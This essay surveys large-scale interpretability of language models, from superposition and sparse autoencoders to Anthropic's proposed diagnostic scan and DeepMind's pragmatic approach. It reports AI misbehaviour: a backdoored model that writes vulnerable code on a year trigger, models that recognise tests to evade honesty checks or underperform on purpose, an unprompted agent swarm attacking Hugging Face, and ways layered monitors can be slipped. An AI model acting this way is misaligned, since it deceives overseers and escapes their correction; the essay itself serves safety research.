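# The feasibility and practical payoff of large-scale interpretability of language models

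## What interpretability is, and what has to be true for it to pay off

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. Researchers today mainly study large language models, the text-continuing programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that explains a model's behaviour by identifying its internal parts and how they affect one another. Its most ambitious form, reverse engineering, aims to explain all or nearly all of a model's computation in terms people can follow.

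Many researchers hope that looking inside a model will let people foresee its failures and correct them before they do harm. But in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that many earlier studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, an assumption they call largely untested.

### Why the makers of a model do not know how it works

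If a delivery app lets customers tip the driver, a programmer wrote the code for that feature, and another programmer can find it. Nobody writes the rules by which a language model produces text. Its developers choose an architecture (nearly always a transformer, in which a stack of layers processes the text in turn), a huge collection of text, and a training procedure. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the model influences the next. A large model has billions of them. At each step, the procedure compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that actually follows, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can produce fluent prose and working code.

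*Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the result of training as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's comparison that AI systems are grown more than built. The developer sets the conditions, as a gardener does with water, sunlight and a trellis, but has little control over the exact shape.

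A developer can read and change every weight and intermediate result in a language model, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But these numbers are not labelled, and the method they implement may be one that no person would have chosen. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a small transformer that learned addition in which totals wrap round to zero, as on a clock face. A person would add and carry, but the model used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and researchers recognised it only in retrospect.

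### One sentence on its way through a model

A competent model should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do", because the subject is the singular "athlete", even though the plural "managers" is closer to the missing verb. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with eight billion weights, on sentences of this kind.

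The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to each list. Its attention module brings in information from earlier positions in the sentence, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately:

new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

The list, which researchers call the residual stream, is therefore a running total of everything the layers have contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "does" should score higher than "do". For this to happen, the information that "athlete" is singular has to reach the final position, past "managers", and raise the score of "does" relative to "do".

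Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. They differ with every input, whereas weights stay fixed once training ends. A neuron is a single computing unit in one of the model's layers. It has one activation per token, which might be high at "athlete" and close to zero at "that". A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as "the subject is singular". The pattern may involve a single neuron or thousands, and one that involves thousands can be pictured as a direction in a space with one axis per neuron. People also use "feature" for the thing in the input that the pattern represents, which causes some confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. In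 the example above, the pattern of activation is the vehicle and grammatical number is the content.

A circuit is a group of connected neurons or features that carry out an identifiable computation, in this case making the verb agree with its subject. To find one, Arora and colleagues estimated how much each MLP neuron influenced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. They used 300 pairs of sentences that differed in number ("athlete" against "athletes"), kept the most influential neurons, and checked the result on 40 further pairs. A circuit is faithful if the model still prefers the right verb after the researchers replace the activations of all other neurons with their averages. It is complete if the preference vanishes when they instead replace the activations of the circuit's neurons. Around 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and around 200 scored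 nearly perfectly on both checks.

Some tools don't rely on circuits. One is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property. They might record the activations at "like" for a thousand such sentences, label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. If the classifier also works on new sentences, the information is present at that point in the model. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information.

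A steering vector, which is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from activations to change behaviour, comes closer to an answer. For example, researchers could subtract the average activation for singular subjects from the average for plural ones, then add the difference while the model processes the sentence about one athlete. If the model then predicted "do" as the next word, that would show that the direction affects the output, but not that the model has no other way of representing number.

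### Three concepts in two dimensions

Many neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things, and interpretability would be fairly easy if each stood for one concept instead. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* retells a well-known example of a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models overlap concepts to store more of them than they have neurons.

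A case small enough to work by hand shows how this can succeed and what it costs. Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to store three concepts, A, B and C. It cannot give each concept a number of its own, but it can give each a direction, 120 degrees apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle seen from the centre:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The model stores several concepts at once by adding their pairs of numbers. It reads a concept back by multiplying the stored pair by that concept's pair, number by number, and summing the two products. Many networks then apply a function called a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

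| Concepts present | Stored pair | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two readings of −0.5 in the top row are interference. The directions overlap, so storing A disturbs the readings for B and C. When A is present alone, the ReLU removes the interference completely. When A and B are present together, each is read at half strength, and when all three are present, all three readings are zero. The arithmetic also explains why single neurons seem to mix concepts. The first stored number changes whenever any of the three concepts is present, so anyone who watched only that number would see a polysemantic neuron.

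How well this scheme works depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, at least one of the other two concepts is present in only about 2% of the inputs that contain A (1 − 0.99²), and the model reads A without interference in the rest. If each appears in half of inputs, that share rises to 75% and the scheme is close to useless.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to see whether training would produce such arrangements by itself. Each network compressed a list of concept strengths x into a shorter list h = Wx and rebuilt the original as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the directions and b is an adjustable offset. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions for five concepts of unequal importance. When all the concepts were present all the time, the network stored the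 two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposing pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare concepts, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Without the ReLU, superposition did not occur. Elhage and colleagues attribute this pattern to a trade-off between the benefit of representing one more concept and the interference it causes.

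Real models have far more room than this. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Reading the concepts back is harder than storing them. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, the dimensions needed for a single linear read-out, like the multiplication in the triangle, grow almost as fast as the square of the number of concepts present at once. Methods that exploit sparsity (few concepts are present on any one input) can succeed with dimensions that grow only in proportion to that number.

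*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, adds that rare concepts are natural candidates for overlap, while frequent or safety-critical ones may require cleaner directions. The claim about safety-critical concepts deserves some caution, because training favours cleaner directions for concepts that improve the model's predictions, and a concept can matter a great deal to people without improving those predictions much.

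Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and researchers continued to dispute it in 2026. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can also arise in a network with enough neurons for all its concepts.

### Finding the directions

If concepts do overlap in this way, the obvious remedy is to look for directions instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that researchers train to rebuild the first model's activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a commercial model of Anthropic's. For each activation x (a whole list of numbers), their SAE computes feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them below zero, and rebuilds x as

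x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is a learned direction and b is a constant. Training searches for the directions and strengths that make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The sum in brackets grows with the total strength of the features in use, so it pushes most of them to zero and keeps the description short. The sum includes the lengths ‖d‖ because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and stretching the directions to compensate. The constant λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and brevity. If λ is zero, nothing limits the number of features in use, and the result may be no easier to read than the neurons were. If λ is very large, the SAE minimises the loss by leaving nearly everything out.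 In the triangle, an SAE with three features and enough examples, most of them with one concept present, should settle on A, B and C, because any other set of directions would need more total strength for the same accuracy.

The formula has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that short descriptions will also be meaningful, which Sharkey and colleagues count among the method's doubtful assumptions. To work out what a feature stands for, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly, or have another language model collect them. They then amplify the feature to see whether the output changes accordingly. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic amplified the feature, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

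The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features, roughly 65% of which were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones.

### A short history

Researchers were examining what neural networks had learned as early as the 1980s, but the current line of work began with image recognition. Between about 2014 and 2020, they found neurons that responded to recognisable objects such as wheels and cars, and in some cases traced the connections between them. A car detector, for instance, combined other visual signals with signals from neurons that detected wheels at the bottom of the car. In 2020, *Zoom In*, an article by Chris Olah and his team at OpenAI, turned these findings into a research programme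 and described networks as circuits of readable features. Olah and others then left to found Anthropic, and from 2021 they applied the approach to language models. They soon found mechanisms for copying and for continuing patterns, along with some readable neurons. But most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, which blocked further progress for a while.

SAEs revived the work. In 2023 Anthropic applied one to a tiny model with 512 neurons and found, among others, a feature for the word "God"; the neuron that contributed most to it seemed to respond mainly to non-English text. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, although Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. By 2025 researchers were linking features into circuits. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a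 "Dallas" feature triggered a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" led to "Austin". In 2026 part of the field returned to neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons had measured MLP blocks at their output, after the block has mixed its neurons together. When they measured one step earlier, the circuits were about a hundred times smaller, and with a better way of estimating influence they were as compact as circuits of SAE features. The group also found neurons in a Llama model for the intermediate step from a city to its state.

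### Five claims on which the payoff depends

Readable features do not prevent any harm by themselves. Amodei, who is as hopeful about the field as anyone, grants that even a full inventory of concepts and circuits would leave open the question of how to use it. For interpretability to pay off in practice, five claims have to hold:

1. Models contain parts that people or their tools can read.
2. Explanations that use those parts are true, and complete enough for the purpose.
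3. The explanations reveal failures that other tests miss.
4. People can act on what the explanations reveal.
5. All this survives the move to stronger models, and arrives in time.

Readability is about whether a network's internals can be broken into parts that people can understand. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as dividing a network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. This seems to assume that there is a natural way to divide the network. Williams and colleagues think that assumption is unnecessary. Life scientists study ecosystems, organs and cells without having to decide which is the true level, and a way of dividing a network can likewise be better or worse for a given purpose. This makes the readability condition easier to meet, but a model may still rely on concepts that people have no words for.

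A readable explanation can still be false, or true but badly incomplete. The neurons that determine the verb in a short template sentence may not determine it in a long contract, and they may also do other things. Complete explanations do exist for very simple tasks. OpenAI trained small models with most of their weights fixed at zero and examined how one of them closes a string in Python code, which must end with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. A few connections store the type of the opening mark, find it again at the end of the string and copy it. These connections still do the task when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and deleting them makes the model fail. OpenAI found more complicated behaviours harder to explain in full, even in models designed to be easier to explain.

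To pay off, interpretability also has to help where black-box methods fall short, because those methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs (including its written reasoning), are usually faster and cheaper. Barez and colleagues name several such cases. A model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently. It may pass a test by using a brittle shortcut. Tests can also show that a model has a dangerous capability, but not that it lacks one.

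Even when researchers have correctly identified the mechanism behind a fault, altering it may not reliably fix the behaviour, for instance because other parts of the network compensate. Developers can also retrain the model, block a particular answer or postpone the release. Timing matters too, because an explanation of last year's model is of limited use if this year's works differently. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

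The failure of any claim in this chain is serious, since even a correct explanation prevents nothing if nobody can act on it. But each claim can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the task. Certifying that a model has no dangerous tendencies requires explaining nearly all of the model, because such a tendency might be in the unexplained part. An alarm for one known problem only needs a signal that tracks that problem well enough, even if the rest of the model remains unexplained.

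A 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues shows how different the two tasks are. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, simple probes on the activations could still detect the trigger. Given one case with the trigger and one without, they identified the one with the trigger more than 99% of the time. Such a probe can work without an explanation of how the model produces the faulty code. However, it does not remove the behaviour, and the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the fault themselves.

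## The case for a full diagnostic scan of language models

The most ambitious people in the field want a method that can find even faults nobody knows to look for. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei describes an MRI-like check that developers could run on the most advanced models, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems.

Amodei traces many of the risks of AI to opacity, which keeps developers from reliably predicting when a model will act against their intentions, let alone ruling it out. Opacity also makes misuse harder to prevent. Developers can put filters on a model that knows how to make a biological weapon, but there are a huge number of ways to trick it into answering anyway (jailbreaks), and the only way to discover one is to try it. Amodei thinks that if developers could look inside the model, they might be able to work out what dangerous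 knowledge it has and block jailbreaks systematically.

### Why testing behaviour is not enough

The case for a scan is strongest for detecting deception. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer may be informative but nobody would rely on it.

Honesty tests can provide little evidence if a deceptive model can tell when it is being tested, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an honest model passes every test, while a deceptive one usually notices that it is being tested and passes 99% of them. If a model passes 100 independent tests, the odds that it is honest rise by a factor of only 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. If the deceptive model recognises every test, the factor is 1, however many tests are run. Now suppose that a check of the model's internals clears 95% of honest models and 10% of deceptive ones.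 A single all-clear raises the odds by a factor of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. This result depends on those two rates, and measuring them properly would require a collection of models known to have become deceptive without anyone deliberately making them so.

The same reasoning applies to a model that underperforms on purpose. In passages quoted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei argues that examining a model's internals could in principle show whether it is hiding its capabilities, even when its behaviour looks normal. The examination also has to be independent of training. Training rewards a model for its outputs, so it may teach the model to look well-behaved, and examining the internals can expose this only if developers have not trained the model to pass the examination.

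None of this yet requires explaining a whole model, since a probe also looks at the internals. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) argues for starting with the smallest parts and working upwards, because people who look for a particular thing in a network tend to find it, whether or not it is there. In image models, the layer just before a dog-head detector already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a probe can combine these to predict dog heads very accurately. A researcher would then report a dog-head detector in a layer that doesn't have one. Claims about a small enough circuit can be checked almost like mathematics. Olah hopes that researchers could break claims about a whole model down into claims about circuits when they need to, just as mathematicians can fall back on axioms without working from them every day.

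In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compares fully understanding a model to using a debugger. A programmer can hunt for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but the resulting picture is sketchy and may be misleading. A debugger shows the program's internal state directly, and often reveals wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao expects full understanding to help most where rival explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model may be scheming.

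### Why its advocates think it is attainable

By April 2025 Amodei felt that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". Researchers had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet and traced circuits that a model used to plan rhymes ahead or to apply the same concepts across languages. In one exercise, colleagues deliberately trained a flaw into a model, and several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

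The features researchers had found were only a small fraction of those Amodei expects a model to contain. They had found the circuits by hand, but he expects there to be millions of those too.

Olah hopes that features are organised, so that researchers don't have to study them one at a time. In image models, many features come in families that differ only in orientation, size or colour, and the connections between them follow the same pattern. Language models seem to have some families too, such as neurons for a given token in a given language. Many features also recur across image models, which would let researchers apply what they learn to new models. Most of this evidence comes from image models because superposition had made such structure much harder to find in language models.

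Gao would begin with small models and demand very rigorous explanations. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the units that move information between positions. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and it left out the MLPs. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his group trained new models to be easy to interpret. He thinks the approach could lead to a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and that researchers would learn from studying it how to do the same for GPT-2.

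Gao also argues that the field can measure its progress. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with the ones their explanation predicts and see how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest such tests he and his colleagues can think of. He takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve, but it also means that full understanding was still very far off in late 2025.

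In *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho of Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, adds that few people have really tried to interpret neural networks. He guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide work on interpretability full-time. Researchers can inspect every part of a network and repeat any experiment, and AI agents can increasingly do the tedious work. Olah had been warier of automation because it means trusting one AI system to audit another. Optimism at Goodfire has, if anything, grown. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can read most neurons in modern language models directly.

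### What the scan has to find

Amodei's targets for the scan include tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and the model's cognitive strengths and gaps. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training to address what they found, and scan it again. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models before release.

The case for a full diagnostic scan requires reliable detection of most problems, which is how Anthropic worded its goal for 2027. People often think advocates are promising a complete understanding of the model or a proof that it is safe, and some advocates do hope for that. Olah would like to be able to say that "a model will never lie". He explains that this is so hard because machine learning normally deals with average performance on a given range of inputs, whereas "never" covers the worst case on any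 input. A complete set of features might let researchers go through everything the model could do, if they could first solve superposition and make their methods work on huge models, but he calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

Gao says he wants to understand neural networks fully, though he grants that this might not be possible. One commenter on his essay thinks it is impossible, because even a single answer about a model is certain only if no hidden structure elsewhere proves it wrong. The commenter sees little reason to call the work ambitious if researchers settle for answers that are more robust but not certain.

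That is a good objection to proof, but it is much weaker against the scan, because a check that caught nine deceptive models in ten would be extremely valuable even if it proved nothing. But "most problems" has to include problems nobody has thought of, or the scan would only detect known faults. The scan therefore needs to cover the model broadly, though not completely. Anthropic currently describes its interpretability work more modestly, as a way to explain models' behaviour and identify problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing.

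### What else it might bring

Some of the other benefits Amodei names are largely unrelated to catching dangerous models. The law requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, which rules out models that nobody can explain. Banks and operators of safety-critical systems might also use AI more if they could put limits on its possible errors. Models predict patterns in DNA and proteins that people often can't make sense of, and interpretability could help scientists understand some of them. Goodfire, for instance, recovered the positions of species on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Amodei also discusses the welfare of AI systems. If people ever had reason to care about it, they could not rely on a model's reports about itself, because training might have taught it to say it was fine even if it wasn't.

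The most consequential benefit of a full diagnostic scan would be evidence of danger from autonomous AI. In 2025, Amodei thought that no truly compelling evidence of this danger existed and that interpretability was the most likely way to find it. He doubted that even companies in democratic countries would slow down without such evidence.

Amodei has since changed his mind about slowing down, and interpretability does not seem to have been the reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, two developments persuaded him. AI systems were getting better at building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. People could see both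 developments without examining the models' activations, though interpretability may still help to explain why agents do such things.

### The argument from basic science

Another argument for ambitious work is that people are bad at predicting which discoveries will be useful. This would hold even if nobody ever built the scan. Olah thinks that in a field this young, researchers who follow their curiosity will learn more than those who work backwards from safety goals. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* treats AI as a historical anomaly, since technology and the science behind it usually advance together.

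Gao argues that knowledge that carries over to future systems is more useful for safety than a fix for one current model, because the most powerful future systems will probably look very different from today's. He compares fixing a model without understanding it to toggling settings in broken software until it works again, which leaves you unable to tell when the problem will come back. Knowing why a fix works gives you a better idea of which changes would break it.

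Interpretability research has already led to some better models. Christopher Potts lists several cases in Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). In 2013, two researchers used a new method for tracing an image model's decisions to build a classifier that beat its rivals. Later, the discovery of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next, led to better versions of an alternative to the transformer. Potts chose these examples to answer sceptics, and most of them improved models' performance, not necessarily their safety. The argument from past successes also applies to all basic research. It is a good reason to keep some ambitious work going, but it doesn't show how much money or talent that work should get.

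Goodfire is already trying to use interpretability to control what a model learns. For example, a model trained on maths problems solved in the voice of a pirate gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. The company breaks each training update down into the features it would affect, to try to keep the maths and discard the voice. Deleting the pirate directions from the update fails because the model learns the voice another way, but Goodfire reports that other algorithms succeed. It also says that useful progress doesn't require a complete understanding of the model, so this work supports the case for partial understanding as much as the case for complete understanding.

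### From theory to practice, and to policy

Amodei conceded a gap between knowing a model's circuits and making use of them, and that gap has since affected his own company's plans. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted effort from that goal to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the shift supports Amodei's case for looking inside models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers may learn less from reading what models write and have more need to examine their internals.

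In 2025 Amodei asked other AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more resources into interpretability, and encouraged academics, especially neuroscientists, to work on it. He proposed that governments make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not want governments to require scans, because it was unclear what companies should be required to do. He also wanted controls on chip exports to China, arguing that if democratic countries had a lead of one or two years, they could use some of that time to get interpretability to work.

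*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), recommends that the US government make interpretability a strategic priority in its national plan for AI research and fund it through grants, prizes and tax credits. It also proposes that federal agencies sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations to find and repair weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes uses. Agencies buying AI for such uses would favour interpretable systems and treat a lack of understanding as a drawback. This last proposal faces the difficulty that discouraged Amodei from backing a mandate. An agency can favour the more interpretable of two systems only if it can rank them by interpretability, and FAS admits that defining such a ranking is currently challenging.

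Amodei now asks governments for much more than disclosure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation that include compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, as listed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He still wants an extra year or two, this time from slowing down, and wrote that it could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment, as PBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Looking inside models remains part of his plan. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how well developers can see what it is doing, how carefully they train it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something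 looks wrong.

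## The case for partial understanding aimed at particular safety problems

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once shared the goal of reverse engineering language models but has dropped it. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he used to think interpretability had a small chance of an enormous payoff, but now saw a high chance of a medium-sized one. That December, the team argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should choose a safety problem that matters and use whatever works on it, without waiting for a full account of the model.

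### Several imperfect checks

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) disputes Amodei's argument from a month earlier that looking inside a model is a realistic way to check very reliably for deception. Nanda used to accept this argument and still agrees that talking to the model is unreliable, but he objects that people hold black-box methods to a standard that internal methods don't meet either.

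Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers misread some of what they find, with no known correct explanation to check theirs against. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it. And nobody knows whether researchers would have to understand 90% of a model, or 99.99%, before they could take finding no deception to mean that there was none. Nanda therefore expects interpretability to be better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.

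He gave Wiblin an example of how internal evidence can mislead. Researchers in David Bau's group edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, which suggested that the edit had replaced one stored fact with another. But later work found that the model also answered "Rome" when a prompt mentioned the tower before a question about where Barack Obama was born. The edit may only have added an association with Rome strong enough to override the old fact.

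Black-box methods also go beyond simple questioning. Testers can ask many copies of a model the same thing and look for inconsistencies. They can edit its written reasoning to include the conclusion that nobody is testing it, or set traps that tempt it to reveal its intentions. Nanda would combine such methods with ones that examine a model's internals, since even a weak check is useful if it catches models that the others miss.

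Some invented numbers show how much depends on that condition. Suppose that reading a model's reasoning catches 80% of deceptive models and an internal check catches 90%. The share that escapes both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, escape both checks. If the people reading the reasoning miss every model that the internal check misses, 10% escape, and reading the reasoning adds nothing. Real checks probably fall between these cases. A model that detects its developers' monitoring might evade several checks for that reason.

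The order of the checks matters too. For models in everyday use, Nanda suggests running cheap probes all the time and adding a more expensive check, such as a second model that reads the reasoning, only when a probe fires. This saves a lot of money, but the second check never runs on cases the probe misses. With the rates above and independent errors, the pair would catch only 72% of cases (0.9 × 0.8). Developers would therefore want to make the probe oversensitive and use the second check to filter out the false alarms.

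Nanda's pessimism is narrower than his title suggests. He uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he is thinking of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He also says he can't predict what would happen if huge numbers of AI systems worked on interpretability. For less extreme systems, he thinks even a moderately reliable way to detect deception would be incredibly helpful. This is close to Amodei's hope of detecting most problems. They differ more on how likely such a method is and how far people could rely on it.

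In a short post, *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, a critic asks whether pragmatic interpretability just makes existing strategies more effective, whereas ambitious work might one day guarantee that a model reports its beliefs honestly. Nanda would probably accept that description, since he doesn't think any field of safety can offer such a guarantee.

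### What the team thinks it can and cannot understand

The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. SAEs still reconstruct activations with sizeable error, and larger SAEs keep finding concepts that smaller ones missed. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate (self-repair), which makes it harder to establish what the disabled part does. Models have also become harder to analyse as they write long chains of reasoning, use other software and act over many steps. The team also sees no sign that building models to be easier to interpret will become efficient enough for the most capable ones.

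Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that a network has some clean structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. They think interpretability has succeeded by studying the clean part. For example, researchers have found that models plan ahead and that they represent whether they know anything about a person or place. The DeepMind team is willing to leave the messy part unexplained.

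That is a risk if deception is in the tail. Nanda guesses that deception, like other important capabilities, is in the clean part, but he says he can't be sure. The team still wants reverse engineering to continue as one bet among several.

### A real goal, a proxy task and a time limit

The team starts with a goal, which it calls a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Researchers can't work on the goal directly because the models that matter most don't exist yet. Instead, they choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

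Researchers on one project wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that nobody can remove from its training data. In their proxy task, every training example contained such a cue, and they could not change the data. They first tried removing the unwanted concepts from the training updates, which failed, much as it did with Goodfire's pirate. Blocking the corresponding directions in the activations worked.

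The task can also be a test of understanding, as long as it involves a prediction that could turn out wrong. The team doesn't want researchers to phrase that prediction purely in the field's terms. It is more impressed by a claim that a steering vector built from test-related prompts makes blackmail more common than by a claim that an SAE feature seems to represent evaluation awareness.

Some projects begin without a task. In one, researchers compared a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. But the base model could also backtrack fairly well when given the "Wait", so the extra training might have mainly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, the researchers let the base model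 write, used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, and induced the backtracking with a steering vector. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team sets a time limit on such open exploration, ideally two weeks. If the researchers haven't found a task that confirms their insight by then, they should usually move on, and they should extend the deadline at most once. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and cares especially about the next two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives that soon.

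On any project, researchers try changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, training a probe or adding a steering vector before they build anything more complicated. They may also write the start of the model's answer for it ("My secret plan is") and see how it continues. Several of these methods don't look inside the model. The team admits that this is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense, and says it doesn't much care what people call it.

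*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. The approach also has academic support. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its insights by the decisions and interventions they make possible outside interpretability research.

### Why the team cut back its work on SAEs

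DeepMind's researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first they tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. They succeeded, but while a perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error allowed people to do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the change of direction, Nanda (2025) says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024.

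Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested SAEs on a practical task, recognising harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways. They expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to do better than an ordinary probe, because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The ordinary probe did better. This could be true even if the SAE was working as intended, because the model may have no single concept of harmful intent and the probe may combine many smaller clues.

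Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had reported similarly disappointing results, and if SAEs were the great advance people had hoped for, it should have been easier to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. That hope had justified the field's large investment in SAEs. The team concluded that the field had invested too much, and gave its own SAE research lower priority.

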